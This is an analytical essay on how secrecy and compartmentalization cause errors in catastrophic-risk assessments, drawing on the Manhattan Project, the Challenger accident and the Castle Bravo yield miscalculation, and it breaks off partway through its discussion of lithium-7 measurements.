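# Secrecy and Compartmentalization as Sources of Error in Catastrophic-Risk Assessment

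## What are secrecy and compartmentalization, and what counts as an error in a risk assessment?

A catastrophic-risk assessment is a judgment of how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. Governments have made many such assessments in secret. From the 1940s onward, physicists and officials inside closed nuclear programs estimated how powerful a test would be, where its fallout (the radioactive material that falls to the ground after an explosion) would land, and how badly a reactor could fail. For years, few outsiders could check their work. Nuclear programs supply most of the evidence on whether secrecy makes assessments worse, because they are old enough that many of their files are now public. The question also applies to AI companies that publish risk reports but keep some of the evidence private.

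The sociologist Edward Shils, quoted in the historical essay *Secrecy*, defined secrecy in 1956 as "the compulsory withholding of knowledge, reinforced by the prospect of sanctions for disclosure". Compulsion distinguishes secrecy from discretion. A scientist who holds back a result until it is ready to publish is being discreet and is free to share it sooner, whereas one in a weapons program can go to prison for talking.

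Governments apply this compulsion through classification, which legally restricts information to people they have approved. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how officials give information a designation such as "Secret" and then restrict access to it. Clearance is the official approval that allows a person to see classified information. It is rarely enough by itself, because under the need-to-know rule even a cleared person sees only what their own task requires. Compartmentalization applies that rule across a whole organization, so each group knows its own part of the program and little of the rest.

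### The Manhattan Project and its rules

These practices took their modern American form in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, wanted people to know whatever their own jobs required "and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Army applied this rule. Regulations required managers to organize employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Officials split up plant blueprints so that no one reader could infer much about the whole, and required suppliers to make and assemble items in different places. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what they were producing.

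Groves thought the rule made people more efficient as well as more discreet. He told a 1954 hearing that if he had shown the senior scientists the whole project, they would have kept "frittering from one thing to another". Quist traces compartmentalization to the National Defense Research Committee rather than the Army. The committee, made up of civilian scientists and administrators, adopted the principle in 1940, largely to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Its secretary later judged that such rigid compartments had been unnecessary.

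Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was more open. In an interview preserved by Voices of the Manhattan Project, its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recalled telling Groves at their first meeting that the work needed a place "where people are free to discuss what they know". According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the laboratory gave written material to anyone who could work more effectively with it, left conversation unregulated, and held a technical colloquium that soon became weekly. Groves complained that the colloquium ranged too widely over the project, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Groves also forbade discussion there of production schedules and of engineering details at the project's other main sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

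Information exchange with those other sites remained restricted. Under an agreement of June 1943, Los Alamos and the project's Chicago laboratory could share only data that would help work at both, and only through named individuals. Some scientists found even this level of secrecy intolerable. Edward Condon, a physicist recruited from Westinghouse, decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful to the war effort back in industry. James Franck, another of the project's physicists, conceded after the war that the officers had been right to be unrelenting, but spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

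A secret program therefore has an outer boundary, which keeps information from the public and foreign governments, and it may have inner ones, which limit what its own members can share with each other. Los Alamos had a very strong outer boundary and comparatively weak inner ones. People assessing a risk there could consult most of the scientific staff but almost nobody outside it.

Congress carried the wartime controls into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that ran both nuclear weapons and nuclear power until two new agencies replaced it in 1975. It also defined "restricted data" as any information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power with that material. Nobody could have access to restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated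 their character, associations and loyalty. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States carried a maximum penalty of death.

Restricted Data differs from other secrets in two ways. Other information becomes classified when an official decides that it should, but Restricted Data is "born classified", a phrase Quist discusses, meaning that anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The category also covers work that the government neither owns nor funds, so a private researcher could in principle produce information that they may not lawfully possess. Because the definition included power production, it covered knowledge about civilian reactors as well as bombs. The same section of the Act also committed the AEC to encouraging the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms which is essential to scientific progress". Congress loosened the rules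 in 1954, mainly so that industry could build reactors, but kept the category.

### Degrees of review

Secrecy is a matter of degree, and in risk assessment it is useful to measure it by who gets to check the work. At one extreme, only its author checks an estimate before it is used. More often, colleagues in the same program also read it. They know the subject, but they tend to share the author's data and assumptions, and need-to-know rules may exclude the one colleague who would have spotted a mistake. A second secret laboratory can do better because its staff have their own methods and some professional interest in finding a rival's errors, though both laboratories may rely on the same measurements.

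A program can also admit cleared outsiders, reviewers who have access to its secrets but do not work for it. Their salaries do not depend on what they find, but the program still chooses them and usually decides what they see and whether anyone else may read their conclusions. All these arrangements are forms of closed review, in which only people the program admits can check the assessment. In open review, anyone competent can check it, because the evidence is published and critics are free to publish their objections.

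*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for people who classify documents for the Department of Energy, gives the standard reason to expect closed review to miss more errors. Few people read a classified report, and possibly none of them has the expertise to review it rigorously. The chapter infers that classified reports may contain more errors than published ones, but it bases this on how review works, not on a count of errors. It also gives an important exception. The Manhattan Project did excellent technical work under heavy secrecy, which the chapter attributes to the project including most of the world's experts in the field. How much a program loses through secrecy depends on how many of the people who could have corrected its errors are excluded.

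Open publication does not guarantee correctness. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites one estimate that as many as one in 100 life-science articles may contain errors serious enough to warrant retraction, and another that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* has flawed statistical results. A fair evaluation of closed review would compare its errors with those in published research.

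### Five kinds of error

To judge whether a risk assessment was wrong, one has to examine the argument behind the probability it gave, because the outcome alone is not enough evidence. Unlikely events sometimes occur, so people who called a disaster unlikely may have reasoned well even if it happened, or badly even if it did not.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters most when the stated probability is tiny. An expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really giving the chance of it on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The full probability is then

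P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

and the expert has supplied only the first factor, P(X | A). Suppose that this factor is one in a billion, that one argument of this type in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that where the argument is flawed the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The second term comes to one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the expert's report. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how wide the gap can be. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable to anything like that degree, so the chance of a flaw in the assessment largely determines how much risk remains.

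Ord and his co-authors write that the flaw may lie in the underlying theory, the model of the problem, or the calculation. A somewhat different division is more useful for the historical cases because it separates mistakes by the kind of reviewer who would catch them.

The simplest kind of error is a wrong number, where the assessors consider the right things but measure or calculate one of them badly. Quist reports that early in the Second World War, German physicists mismeasured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. American physicists had the right value and had deliberately withheld it from publication. The German measurement was not part of a risk estimate, but wrong numbers in risk estimates are also usually corrected by repeating the measurement or having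 someone else check the work.

An omitted process is a cause or effect that matters to the result but is missing from the model. Rechecking the arithmetic will not reveal it, since every figure may be correct, so somebody has to think of the missing process. The usual nuclear example is Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test whose yield (the energy released, given in tons of TNT) was more than twice the prediction.

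Assessors who omit a consequence may predict the event itself correctly but leave out part of the harm that follows. For example, a study might count the people a bomb's blast would kill but ignore those who would die in the fires. In such cases, the missing expertise often belongs to another discipline, such as medicine or meteorology.

Assessors can also give too narrow a range, expressing far more certainty than the evidence supports even when their best estimate is reasonable. The relevant standard is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If the claims a group calls 90 percent certain prove true only 60 percent of the time, the group is overconfident. A single bad forecast is rarely enough to show this.

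Finally, a correct finding may never reach those who need it. In the 1960 US presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy alleged a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. As *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* recounts, intelligence from secret overflights indicated otherwise, but Vice President Richard Nixon could not reveal it, and voters chose without it. The analysis had been done properly, but for anyone who had to decide without the finding, the effect was much the same as if the analysis had been wrong.

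None of this covers concealment, in which officials hold a correct estimate and hide or misstate it so that other people will not learn of the danger or the wrongdoing. A National Academies review of the Energy Department's classification system warns that classification can become a "refuge for scoundrels". According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the AEC suppressed documents describing how physicians had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium. That was a grave abuse of secrecy, but not an error of assessment. Concealment can be hard to distinguish from undelivered findings, since in both cases someone withholds something true, but the two differ in purpose. The secrecy around the overflights existed to protect an intelligence source, and the voters' ignorance was a side effect. A reassuring public statement therefore does little to show whether officials misjudged a risk or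 concealed it, unless we know what they believed in private.

Knowingly accepting a risk is also not an error. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves knew what was in the file and ordered the clearance anyway, because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Whether that decision was reckless or wise, Groves had considered the danger, so critics can dispute only how he weighed it.

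### When is secrecy to blame?

Secret programs make mistakes that open ones would have made as well. To attribute an error to secrecy, three further questions need answers.

- Was the missing knowledge available outside? If nobody anywhere understood the process that the assessors left out, publication would have changed nothing.
- Could outsiders have seen enough to apply it? An expert may hold the relevant fact and have no idea that a secret calculation depends on it.
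- Would officials have listened in time? Open criticism can arrive after the decision, or arrive early and meet with a shrug.

If the answer to any of these three questions is no, secrecy is largely ruled out as a cause of that error. All three answers involve some guesswork about events that did not happen, but some guesses are better supported than others. A dated publication is good evidence that outsiders had the knowledge. It is usually much harder to tell whether officials would have acted on a warning they never received.

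"Outside" can mean outside a compartment as well as outside the program. The physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had kept American scientists from realizing, in the fall of 1940, that they could separate enough of the light isotope of uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who did not work in compartments, reached that conclusion and passed it to Washington in mid-1941. On Szilard's account, the answer to the first two questions is yes, since the British scientists had the knowledge and the means to apply it. A yes to the third is more doubtful for 1940, when the American effort was small and its official committee cautious. Szilard estimated the delay at eighteen months, but he was among the system's fiercest critics. Quist claims only that compartmentalization caused a significant delay in at least one instance.

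### Limits of the historical record

The surviving evidence overrepresents failures. An explosion far larger than forecast leads to inquiries, lawsuits and memoirs, while a correct forecast may leave only a line in a technical report that nobody has had reason to request. Historians cannot calculate an error rate from the failures alone, because they don't know how many sound assessments the same secret programs produced.

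The distortion from closed files is harder to predict, because they may hold failures, quiet successes or both. The National Academies describe a "ratchet effect": an official who wrongly keeps a document secret can release it later, but one who wrongly releases it cannot take it back, so cautious officials tend to keep documents closed. Alex Wellerstein, who wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy, chose not to seek a clearance. The Los Angeles Review of Books quotes him explaining that this left gaps in the story but allowed him to share what he had found. A historian with a clearance would have fewer gaps but less freedom to share the findings.

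Insiders could also be wrong about their own program. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reported on a then newly declassified page of the Manhattan Project's internal history. Its wartime writers believed that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak. In fact, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, each unaware of the other's spying. A classified document is valuable evidence of what insiders believed, but its classification doesn't make it more authoritative.

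The hardest problem is separating the effects of secrecy from those of the conditions that usually accompanied it. The early weapons programs were also new and hurried. The National Counterintelligence Center quotes Groves on the principle behind his security decisions: "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." People who work fast on unfamiliar physics make mistakes whether or not their work is secret. But wartime Los Alamos also had an unusual concentration of talent, which may make secrecy look less harmful than it would be in an ordinary organization. The most informative cases are the few in which open and closed groups assessed the same hazard at about the same time.

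## How can secrecy make a risk estimate worse, and how can it make one better?

Secrecy limits who can check a risk assessment for flaws and how much they can see, and it may also affect what they are willing to report. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how large some of these effects could be.

### The number of reviewers and their training

Suppose an assessment contains one serious flaw, and each reviewer, working independently, has a 10 percent chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 percent for five reviewers and 99.5 percent for fifty. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the detection rate in a real weapons program. But a small panel is much less likely than a large readership to find a flaw that most readers would overlook.

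Extra reviewers help far less if they share a blind spot. Suppose that 30 percent of the possible flaws are ones no cleared person could recognize, perhaps because the program has no specialist in the relevant branch of medicine or chemistry. The chance of detection becomes 0.7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which never rises above 70 percent. A program with fifty cleared reviewers would gain less than half a percentage point by clearing fifty more from the same background. If it instead admitted five outsiders who each had a 10 percent chance of spotting any flaw, whatever its kind, detection would rise from about 70 percent to 82 percent.

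Shared training is one source of such blind spots. A NASA manager once told the sociologist Diane Vaughan that managers and engineers at the agency were all engineers, "so by training we think alike". *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who told a Senate committee in 1946 that "in one country there is always a certain inbreeding of ideas". This inbreeding may be worse in a cleared group, which is much smaller than a country.

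Errors can also persist in open research. Ord and colleagues point out that biologists miscounted the human chromosomes as 48, rather than 46, for more than thirty years. Reviewers can't correct an error that depends on something nobody has discovered yet. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but he left out radioactive heating because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. Publication also allows many people to check a work carefully but doesn't ensure that they will. An error in a search routine in Java's standard software libraries went unnoticed for nine years, even though programmers all over the world relied on those libraries.

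### Missed flaws and very small probabilities

In the formula from Ord and colleagues, P(not A) is the chance that an assessment's argument is flawed, and review can reduce it. In their example, that chance was one in a thousand, enough to raise the total risk from one in a billion to about one in a million. If reviewers who catch 70 percent of flaws find none, the chance of a flaw falls to about three in ten thousand, and the total risk to about three in ten million. That is still 300 times the assessment's figure of one in a billion, and a panel that can catch at most 70 percent of flaws cannot reduce it further. Reviewers who catch 99.5 percent of flaws and find none would bring the total down to about six in a billion.

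The one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a rough guess, which Ord and colleagues support with data on retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six of every 100,000 articles. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 per 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. So the number of known errors in a body of work depends heavily on how hard people look for them, and a short list of known errors in classified reports is poor evidence that the reports contain few.

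The same paper describes a flaw that went unnoticed for years in a public risk analysis. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about thirty steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. It also treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion that the risk was very small.

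### Knowledge divided between groups

Some errors lie in how two pieces of work fit together. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because control software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units while NASA's software expected metric ones. Each program could look correct to the people who wrote it. No secrecy was involved, and an ordinary conversation could have exposed the mismatch.

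Need-to-know rules can forbid that conversation. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* notes that new information often reaches unclassified laboratories through a well-connected staff member who talks to people elsewhere and passes on what is useful. The chapter found no sign of such go-betweens in classified fields, where information mostly travels in written reports. A written report covers the questions its author thought of, which is a handicap when the danger lies in an omitted process.

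A group that controls the evidence can also easily dismiss its critics. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a forum post based on published histories, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, found serious problems with plans to aim nuclear weapons at Soviet forces. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, did not disclose its intelligence capabilities, so it could dismiss the analysis with more confidence than was justified.

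### Structural secrecy

An organization can hide information from itself without intending to. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, an idea she developed while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals (O-rings) in a booster rocket failed, and all seven crew members died. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

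The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that NASA managers had suppressed information. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains why she came to disagree about the years before the accident. She found that everyone involved knew hot gas had repeatedly damaged the seals, but they didn't realize how serious this was, partly because the agency's structure obscured it.

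Before each launch, engineers presented their risk assessments to a review with four tiers. At the lowest tier, they argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. At the top tier, the presentation was only two pages and ten minutes long, and it no longer included the contradictory data. The review was adversarial and anyone could attend, yet it endorsed the decision to keep flying. NASA also had safety regulators outside the project, but they inspected infrequently, and problems reached them only if the engineers had already defined them as serious.

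Each warning was also easy to discount on its own. A flight would come back with damage, engineers would make a repair, and several clean flights would follow. Once damage became frequent, people came to treat it as routine. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance".

Classification did not cause any of this, so secrecy laws are not necessarily to blame when a classified program loses a warning between its layers. The laws do make the loss harder to repair, because an engineer whose warning never reached the top may not lawfully take it to anyone else. Making a failure public does not necessarily fix the problem either. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes the same lack of communication between layers of NASA before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, long after the Challenger inquiry had published its findings.

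### Reviewers who depend on the program

A reviewer who notices a flaw also has to report it. Suppose five reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of noticing a flaw, but mention it only half the time because the program pays them or controls their next assignment. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 23 percent instead of 41 percent. After the Challenger accident, one engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure".

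Secrecy increases this dependence by removing the alternatives. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article, which observed that the only experts on a secret new weapon are often people with a vested interest in it, so Congress may have no choice but to accept their word. The chapter also reports that the British navy, deciding in secret in 1912 and 1913, chose the inferior system for aiming its ships' guns and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

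A reviewer from outside the program can still be biased. Ord and colleagues warn that people who build a model with an answer in mind tend to reach that answer, whether they are protesters who expect danger or advocates who expect safety. They propose that one team attempt an objective assessment while a second argues for the danger, and that the teams criticize each other's work in repeated rounds. A secret program could do this internally, as long as members of the second team could argue their case well without hurting their careers.

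### Failures that teach nobody else

Small accidents are a useful check on estimates of large ones. If an assessment implies that minor failures should happen once in a thousand operations, and they happen once in a hundred, something is wrong with it. Secrecy can leave each group with too few cases to notice the discrepancy. Suppose a failure occurs once in a hundred operations and five programs have each carried out twenty. Any one program has an 18 percent chance of having seen the failure. If the programs pooled their records, they would have a 63 percent chance of having at least one case to study.

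Outsiders may also need the records to correct the lesson an official inquiry drew. The Challenger commission could compel NASA to produce documents, and it later deposited its evidence at the National Archives, which gave Vaughan access to more than 122,000 pages. Thirteen months into her research, she discovered that NASA's rules allowed actions the commission had described as violations. If the files had stayed closed, the commission's account would have been very hard to challenge.

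### Independence and diversity

Open discussion can also introduce error, because people who hear each other's opinions may stop thinking independently. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows why independence is valuable. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a group voting between two answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each member has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 75 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent.

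Keeping assessors apart does not guarantee that their errors are independent. People who have never met may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, and a misleading measurement that they share can mislead them all. Compartments protect independence only if each group gathers its own evidence, which is also the main attraction of a rival secret laboratory. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest version of the theorem that allows for common influences, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible.

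The theorem also assumes that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If a problem is so misleading that each person has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority of a group of 101 will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. An omitted process can create this situation, because everyone's training leads them to the same wrong answer. A vote would then overrule the one person who knew better, but a review can succeed if that person speaks and the others listen.

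*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) gives another argument for limiting communication. Four medical researchers are deciding whether to test a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. Their initial estimates of the chance that it is better are 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, and only the two with estimates above 50 percent test it. By bad luck, both get results that count slightly against it. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. They all then prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to 56 percent and she would have kept testing.

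Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers arranged in a ring, who saw only their two neighbors' results, settled on the better option more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, because a run of unlucky results stayed local and some of them kept experimenting. However, they took much longer. Across all possible networks of six researchers, the most reliable had few connections, while the fastest had many.

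Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that poor communication helped only where learning was especially hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and nearly equal options. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. When the difference was even slightly larger, the advantage often disappeared but the delay remained. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that anything that preserves diversity can also do harm by keeping a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

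Catastrophic-risk assessment may resemble these hard cases because it has few specialists and scarce data, but the simulated researchers learn by trying the uncertain option repeatedly, which nobody can do with a catastrophe. The results also support only the kind of closure that still lets a good result reach everyone eventually, since every researcher in the ring is connected to the rest through neighbors. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which tightly knit groups do best when weak links carry information slowly between them. These findings support loose internal boundaries, but they give no reason to exclude outside experts altogether, since people who never see the problem add no diversity to the work on it.

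### Candor and dangerous knowledge

Privacy may also make people more honest. An engineer who expects opponents or lawyers to read every memo has a reason to leave doubts out of it. During the Challenger hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" in the engineering charts for the boosters and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase in charts for other parts of the shuttle. It was standard language for the dangers that remained after engineers had done everything the safety procedure required. People who see their routine language treated as evidence of recklessness may well write more guardedly next time, though the episode does not prove it. An organization can also keep its discussions private and still publish the final assessment and its evidence.

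The strongest reason for secrecy is that a detailed account of how a disaster could happen may help someone cause it. In 1940, before the government imposed any rule, American physicists began withholding their results on nuclear fission from journals for fear of helping Germany. They still sent the results to other American fission researchers, so they kept much of the benefit of review while keeping the work from Germany. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* recommends the same approach for hazardous subjects in general, with people arguing about them vigorously inside a secure group rather than avoiding them.

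How much protection secrecy gives depends on how soon others would find the same thing. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* recounts that in the spring of 1939, groups in three countries independently measured, within a few weeks of each other, roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. If one group had kept its result secret, it would have gained very little time.

### Wartime secrecy orders on patents

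In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) measured both the protection secrecy gave and the harm it did. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 of those it received. It lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for longer, and compared the rest with ordinary patents from the same years and technical fields.

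The orders did keep technology hidden. Gross found that technical words from the titles of secret patents, where they had first appeared, jumped in use in other patents and in books only in 1945, when the orders ended. But firms that had received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields. This shift lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts.

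Longer secrecy also meant that fewer people built on an invention. Among firms without such contracts, and relative to comparable ordinary patents, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had stayed hidden for years. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three to four years after the original and then faded, which Gross interprets as a lost generation of follow-on inventions rather than permanent forgetting. Citations measure later invention, so they don't measure how many mistakes secrecy preserved. They do show that people who would have used the hidden work went without it, and such people are often the ones who find errors.

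Gross found no detectable loss of citations for firms that held contracts with the government's wartime research office. Those firms could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, which may be why secrecy affected their citations less.

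## Why did Castle Bravo explode with more than twice its predicted force?

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, which draws energy from fusing light atomic nuclei, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Bravo, was the first in the Operation Castle series. It yielded 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, and is still the largest American nuclear explosion. Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose scientists designed the device, says they had predicted 6 to 7 megatons.

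Nobody disputes the size of the error in Bravo's predicted force, but its cause is now an open question. In the popular account, the designers treated lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, as inert, but it reacted. This account is why Bravo is the usual example of an omitted process, and it seems to show a small closed group overlooking physics that a wider readership might have noticed. In 2024, two Los Alamos scientists wrote that the account was false.

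The designers were in a hurry. The Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the United States responded with a program to produce a usable weapon as soon as possible. Kunkle and Ristvet write in their official history, *Castle Bravo* (2013), that some scientists, senators and generals thought the future of the free world might depend on the result.

### What the designers expected

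Published accounts of the predicted yield differ. *Castle Bravo*, a Brookings Institution commentary, puts it at 5 to 6 megatons. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives 6 megatons as the maximum. If that is right, the designers had effectively ruled out a yield as large as the actual one.

Kunkle and Ristvet give a different account. In December 1953, William Ogle, who commanded the scientific task group, was pressing the design team for an official statement of the yield. On 18 February 1954, eleven days before the test, a radiotelegram gave him and Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, a most probable yield and an upper limit. Kunkle and Ristvet say only that the most probable yield was substantially less than the maximum. The upper limit was about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Kunkle and Ristvet set out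 to correct legends about Bravo and often defend the people who ran it, but here they cite a dated message, which is better evidence than a figure in a later summary.

The task force planned the protection of people around the maximum possible yield and the protection of equipment around the most probable one. Ogle went further and based safety measures for personnel on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths. The unexpectedly high yield destroyed much of the spare equipment on one of Bikini's islands, according to *Operation Castle* (Coleman, 1959), a military report later released with its secret passages removed.

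The two histories are hard to reconcile on aircraft distances. Kunkle and Ristvet include these distances among the measures that Ogle based on his higher limit. Coleman reports that the yield was about 25 percent above the figure used to position the aircraft studying the explosion's effects, which implies that their planners had assumed about 12 megatons. The blast damaged one of them, a B-36 bomber, which needed new bomb-bay doors. These aircraft had to fly fairly close to collect useful data, so their planners may have accepted a smaller margin.

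On the official account, the designers' range only just included the actual yield. They had been more cautious about Mike, a thermonuclear test in 1952. Los Alamos expected 10 megatons from Mike and allowed for an outside possibility of 50, and the measured yield was 10.4. The upper limit was five times the expected yield for Mike but only a little over twice for Bravo, even though Bravo was the first American test of this type of fuel. The accurate forecast for Mike may have made the designers more confident than one success justified.

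These forecasts were also harder to make than some other safety judgments. Wartime physicists only had to show that a bomb would fall far short of igniting the atmosphere, whereas Bravo's designers had to predict the size of the explosion.

### The other Castle tests

A single result at the edge of a range could be bad luck, so the other tests in the series are useful evidence. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Report of Commander, Task Group 7.1* (1954) states that the program planned about seven explosions, six of them in the megaton range. Six explosions took place. *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982), an official history mainly about radiation exposure, lists their measured yields but not the forecasts. The last column of the table below therefore has entries only for the two tests that Coleman singles out for unexpected yields.

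| Test | Date in 1954 | Measured yield (megatons) | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 1 March | 15 | More than twice the 5 to 7 megatons expected |
| Romeo | 27 March | 11 | – |
| Koon | 7 April | 0.11 | Far below: blast at one test structure was about a tenth of the forecast |
| Union | 26 April | 6.9 | – |
| Yankee | 5 May | 13.5 | – |
| Nectar | 14 May | 1.69 | – |

The Castle forecasts erred in both directions. Koon, a device from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, was so weak that the task force canceled a later test, since the result showed that the next device would not work either. Sonicbomb, a website about nuclear tests and a much weaker source than the official histories, reports that two Castle devices more than doubled their predicted yields. If so, at least three of the six forecasts were badly wrong. Coleman lists "extreme variations in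 actual and predicted yields" among the difficulties that disrupted the measurement program.

The errors ran in both directions, which suggests that neither laboratory could yet reliably predict the yield of such devices, rather than that designers exaggerated what their devices could do. Livermore's result gives little reason to think that review by a rival laboratory would have corrected the Bravo forecast.

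Underestimating a yield is more dangerous than overestimating it. When Koon fell short, the military lost an experiment, because the blast was too weak to test the concrete structure they had built. A yield far above the forecast can kill people who thought they were at a safe distance. For safety, a planner should therefore care much more about the top of the range than about the most probable figure.

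Fully testing the designers' calibration would require the yield range they gave for every device, and outsiders have only part of that record. One reader of Wellerstein's article linked to a government discussion of yield uncertainties in the Castle series, which the reader described as "somewhat redacted".

### The lithium-7 explanation

Natural lithium is a mixture of two stable isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 92 percent is lithium-7 and the rest is lithium-6. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it can produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that serves as fusion fuel. Lithium-7 can also produce tritium, but only when the neutron is moving much faster.

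The usual explanation is that Bravo's designers counted on the lithium-6 and assumed the lithium-7 would contribute nothing. The lithium-7 also produced tritium, and the yield was more than twice the prediction. The Brookings commentary says more vaguely that the scientists did not realize how much their lithium fuel would contribute.

The historian Lorna Arnold gave a more dramatic account in *Britain and the H-Bomb*, which another reader quoted beneath Wellerstein's article. She wrote that the designers ignored a reaction in the lithium-7, realized their mistake, and sent a warning that reached the test staff too late. If she was right, Bravo was partly a case of a correct finding reaching the people who needed it too late. The reader had not found the story in any other document. It may be a distorted memory of the February telegram, which also warned of a higher yield but arrived in time.

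Wellerstein replied that "ignored" could not be correct. As he understood it, the program had planned well before Bravo to test a fuel made only of lithium-7, although it did not expect good results. Somebody must therefore have made at least a rough calculation. His reply was informal and cited no document. If he is right, the program's mistake was to doubt that the lithium-7 reaction mattered, not to overlook it, and a better measurement could have corrected that doubt.

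The history of the measurements makes the usual explanation look plausible. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, trace how physicists learned the probability that a neutron would cause each reaction. Los Alamos had studied lithium-6 during the war, but few laboratories had a source of neutrons fast enough to study the lithium-7 reaction. On the day of the Bravo test, a physics journal published one of the first papers on the lithium-7 reaction, by a Los Alamos physicist. His estimate was about a seventh of the modern value, although it covered only one of the ways the reaction can produce tritium.

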